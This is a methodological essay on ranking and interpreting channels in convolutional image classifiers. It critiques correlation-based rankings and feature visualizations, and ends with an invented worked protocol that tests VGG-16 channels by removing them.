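Casacuberta and colleagues rank channels by how closely each one's map follows the logit of the correct class. In the first layer of their network for handwritten digits, each map has 26 by 26 positions, so one channel supplies 676 values per image. They compress these values into a smaller set that keeps as much of the variation as possible, since a maximum or mean would lose the variety within the map. An algorithm then transforms each number in the smaller set, and the logit, in whatever way maximizes the correlation.

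The transformations can reveal relationships that ordinary correlation misses. Suppose a channel's activations on five images are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the logits are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The ordinary correlation is zero, but subtracting 3 from each activation and squaring the result gives the logits, so the maximal correlation is 1. A channel can therefore score high even if its stronger responses sometimes go with a lower logit. The method also fits the transformations and measures the correlation on the same images, so part of the score may come from chance patterns in those images.

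Many of the top channels for digits respond to the digit's edges, corners and surroundings rather than its overall shape. Casacuberta and colleagues call these reverse channels and note that their weights have a negative mean. They are nearly inactive on the image synthesized to maximize the digit's logit. Similarly, when ResNet-18 was given photographs of Egyptian cats, channel 6 of the first layer ranked second, though it responded to the object next to the cat. Channel 24 ranked last, though it consistently responded to the cat itself.

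This may be partly because every image in the set shows a cat. A channel that responds about equally to all cats can't explain why the logit differs between images, even if it contributes a lot to each one. A channel that responds to the surroundings varies more, and the surroundings may affect how confidently the network recognizes the cat. The ranking measures what varies with the score within a class, so it can miss channels that the network needs to recognize the class.

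Casacuberta and colleagues found no relation between their ranking and the channels' maximum or mean activations. But they measured those activations on the synthesized image of the class, so the result doesn't show how well their ranking would agree with an activation ranking on a photograph.

A channel can also correlate with the logit without affecting it. Suppose channels Y and Z have identical activations on every photograph, and the logit is 2 times Y plus 0 times Z. Both correlate perfectly with the logit, but removing Z doesn't change it. In practice, a cat that fills the frame could raise the activations of many channels and the logit together. Casacuberta and colleagues leave removing channels to future work, so we still don't know how much their top channels affect the output.

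The same caution applies to their study of a network that predicted air pollution levels from photographs of London streets. A channel that detects trees ranked second in its layer, and they conclude that trees are especially predictive of pollution. The network may well use trees, but streets with more trees also differ in width, traffic and buildings.

### Variance and class separation

*ChannelExplorer* can sort channels by how much their summary values vary across images, by the distance between classes, or by the size of their filter weights. The default is the distance between classes, which it calculates by taking the Euclidean distance between the list of a channel's values on one class's images and the list for another class's images, then adding up these distances over all pairs of classes.

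The table applies these measures to three invented channels with two images of dogs and two of cats.

| Channel | Dogs | Cats | Mean | Variance | Class distance | Difference between class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 4 |
| O | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3 | 9 | 8.5 | 0 |

Ranking by mean activation puts M first, although M doesn't distinguish between any of the images. Variance and class distance both put M last, which is better for finding channels that separate classes. But both also put O above N, although O responds to one dog and one cat. Class distance compares the first dog with the first cat and the second dog with the second cat. The order of the images is arbitrary, yet swapping the two cats would reduce O's class distance from 8.5 to 0. The difference between class means doesn't depend on image order, and it puts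 N first. Like variance and class distance, it depends on each channel's scale.

*ChannelExplorer* includes a test that removes channels of Inception V3, starting from the bottom of the default order, and measures the network's precision on ImageNet. Removing the bottom 74 per cent didn't affect precision. This suggests that the low-ranked channels were dispensable, but the paper's main text doesn't compare the result with removing 74 per cent of the channels at random. If the network has a lot of spare capacity, random removal might also do little harm, and the ordering would then explain little of the result. The paper also warns that a channel that contributes little for the selected classes may be useful for others.

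### Interpreting the chosen channel

The pictures used to interpret a chosen channel can also mislead. Its top photographs may show only one of several features that it detects, as with the ResNet-50 channel for skiing that also responds to dog-like animals. A synthesized image shows something that strongly activates the channel, which may not be what activated it in this photograph.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can use such pictures to work out which part of an image drives a channel. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two versions of it, one with a square patch placed where it reduced the activation most and the other with the patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants saw both versions, along with nine reference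 images for the channel, and had to choose the version that activated the channel more.

People were right 68 per cent of the time with synthesized images as references, 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds of references, including ordinary photographs, and 60 per cent with no references. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so more than half of the improvement over chance with synthesized images was possible without knowing anything about the channel. Always choosing the version that left the main object more visible would have given about 63 per cent. The two researchers who designed the task did only slightly better than the other participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

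Borowski and colleagues had earlier found that people were much more accurate when they only had to say which of two new photographs strongly activated a channel. The tasks differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that reference images are better for predicting which pictures will activate a channel than for finding which part of a picture is responsible. This is a limitation for someone who wants to know whether a channel responded to the dog or to the grass. The results also varied widely between channels, and a square patch of fixed size can't isolate every feature.

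In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether a network processes synthesized images in the same way as photographs. They synthesized an image for each class of GoogLeNet and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. For example, if the activations in some layer had a correlation of 0.5 for two cat photographs, 0.2 for a cat and an airplane, and 0.23 for a cat photograph and the synthesized cat, the scaled similarity would be (0.23 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.1.

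For about the first two thirds of the layers, the scaled similarity was close to 0, so a photograph of a cat was about as similar to the synthesized cat as to a photograph of something else. The similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That seems right about the path through the layers, but less clearly right about what a unit responds to, since two quite different images can both contain the feature that a late unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues tested only units in the last layer, where the correct class of each unit is known, so the result is indirect evidence about channels in earlier layers.

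They also proved that very little about the rest of a unit's behaviour can be inferred from its highest and lowest points. Suppose two channels both reach their maximum of 10 on the same image of a dog and their minimum of 0 on the same image of the sky. One could be at 0 on grass and the other at 9, and a visualization of the extremes would be identical for both. Someone who knows only these extremes can predict 5 for every image and be wrong by at most 5, and no other method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. Trained networks may be more regular than this worst case, but a researcher who relies on that regularity is making an assumption that can't be checked with the visualization.

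Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change what its visualizations show while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. They still consider visualizations useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis and recommend always combining them with other methods, such as dataset examples. *VITAL* (2025) proposes a method for making visualizations easier to understand. These visualizations would still have to pass the comparison with photographs before they counted as evidence of how the network processes photographs.

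### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to know which channels of conv5_3 in VGG-16 help it to tell golden retrievers from Labradors. All the numbers below are invented. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the measure of behaviour in advance. Here it is the gap between the two logits, golden retriever minus Labrador.
2. Divide the photographs before running any of them. The researcher uses 30 golden retrievers for selection and holds out 100 others, half of them on lawns and half indoors. Photographs of the same dog all go into the same set. Another 1,000 photographs of many classes serve as a reference.
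3. Rank the 512 channels on the selection photographs by their maximum after ReLU, converted to a quantile of each channel's own values on the reference photographs and averaged over the 30. Keep the top ten, and add ten drawn at random from the rest for comparison.
4. Estimate how much each of the 20 channels contributes to the gap on the selection photographs, and keep the sign.
5. Inspect the maps, top photographs and visualizations, then write down what each channel seems to detect and what removing it should do.
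6. Remove the channels one at a time on the held-out photographs by setting each to its mean, and record the change in the gap. Repeat with zero as the replacement.
7. Check whether the channels still rank high on the held-out photographs, separately for lawns and indoors.

The short list saves computation in step 6. With one replacement value, removing each of 20 channels in turn on 100 photographs takes 2,000 forward passes, while testing every channel in the layer would take 51,200.

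Suppose three of the top ten channels give these results when the replacement value is the mean. All three had an average quantile of at least 97 per cent on the selection photographs.

| Channel | Estimated contribution | Quantile, lawn | Quantile, indoors | Fall in gap, lawn | Fall in gap, indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1.1 | 96% | 95% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 207 | 0 | 97% | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| 388 | 0.6 | 98% | 52% | 0.7 | 0 |

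Channel 31 is the kind of channel the researcher was looking for. If the fall in the gap varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 2, its standard error over 100 photographs is 0.2, and a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.3. With 20 channels tested, about one would pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance, so a stricter threshold of 0.25 per cent is appropriate, which a fall of 4.5 standard errors easily passes. The researcher should also check that removing the ten random channels typically has a much smaller effect.

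Channel 207 responds reliably to golden retrievers but doesn't help distinguish them from Labradors. It may detect something that both breeds share, or another channel may provide the same information. An activation ranking alone would have put it beside channel 31.

Channel 388 probably responds to grass, which would explain its high rank on the 30 selection photographs if most were taken outdoors. It does affect the gap, but only on lawns, which suggests that the network treats a lawn as evidence for a golden retriever. Photographs of empty lawns and of Labradors on lawns would test this. Without the held-out photographs of dogs indoors, the researcher might have mistaken the channel for a detector of golden fur.

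The published account should give the layer, the number of channels ranked, the statistic, whether the values came from before or after ReLU, the reference set, and the rule for choosing the short list. It should also include the channels that failed. "We found three channels that distinguish golden retrievers" and "Three of the ten highest-ranked channels passed the removal test" can describe the same experiment, but only the second shows that seven channels failed.
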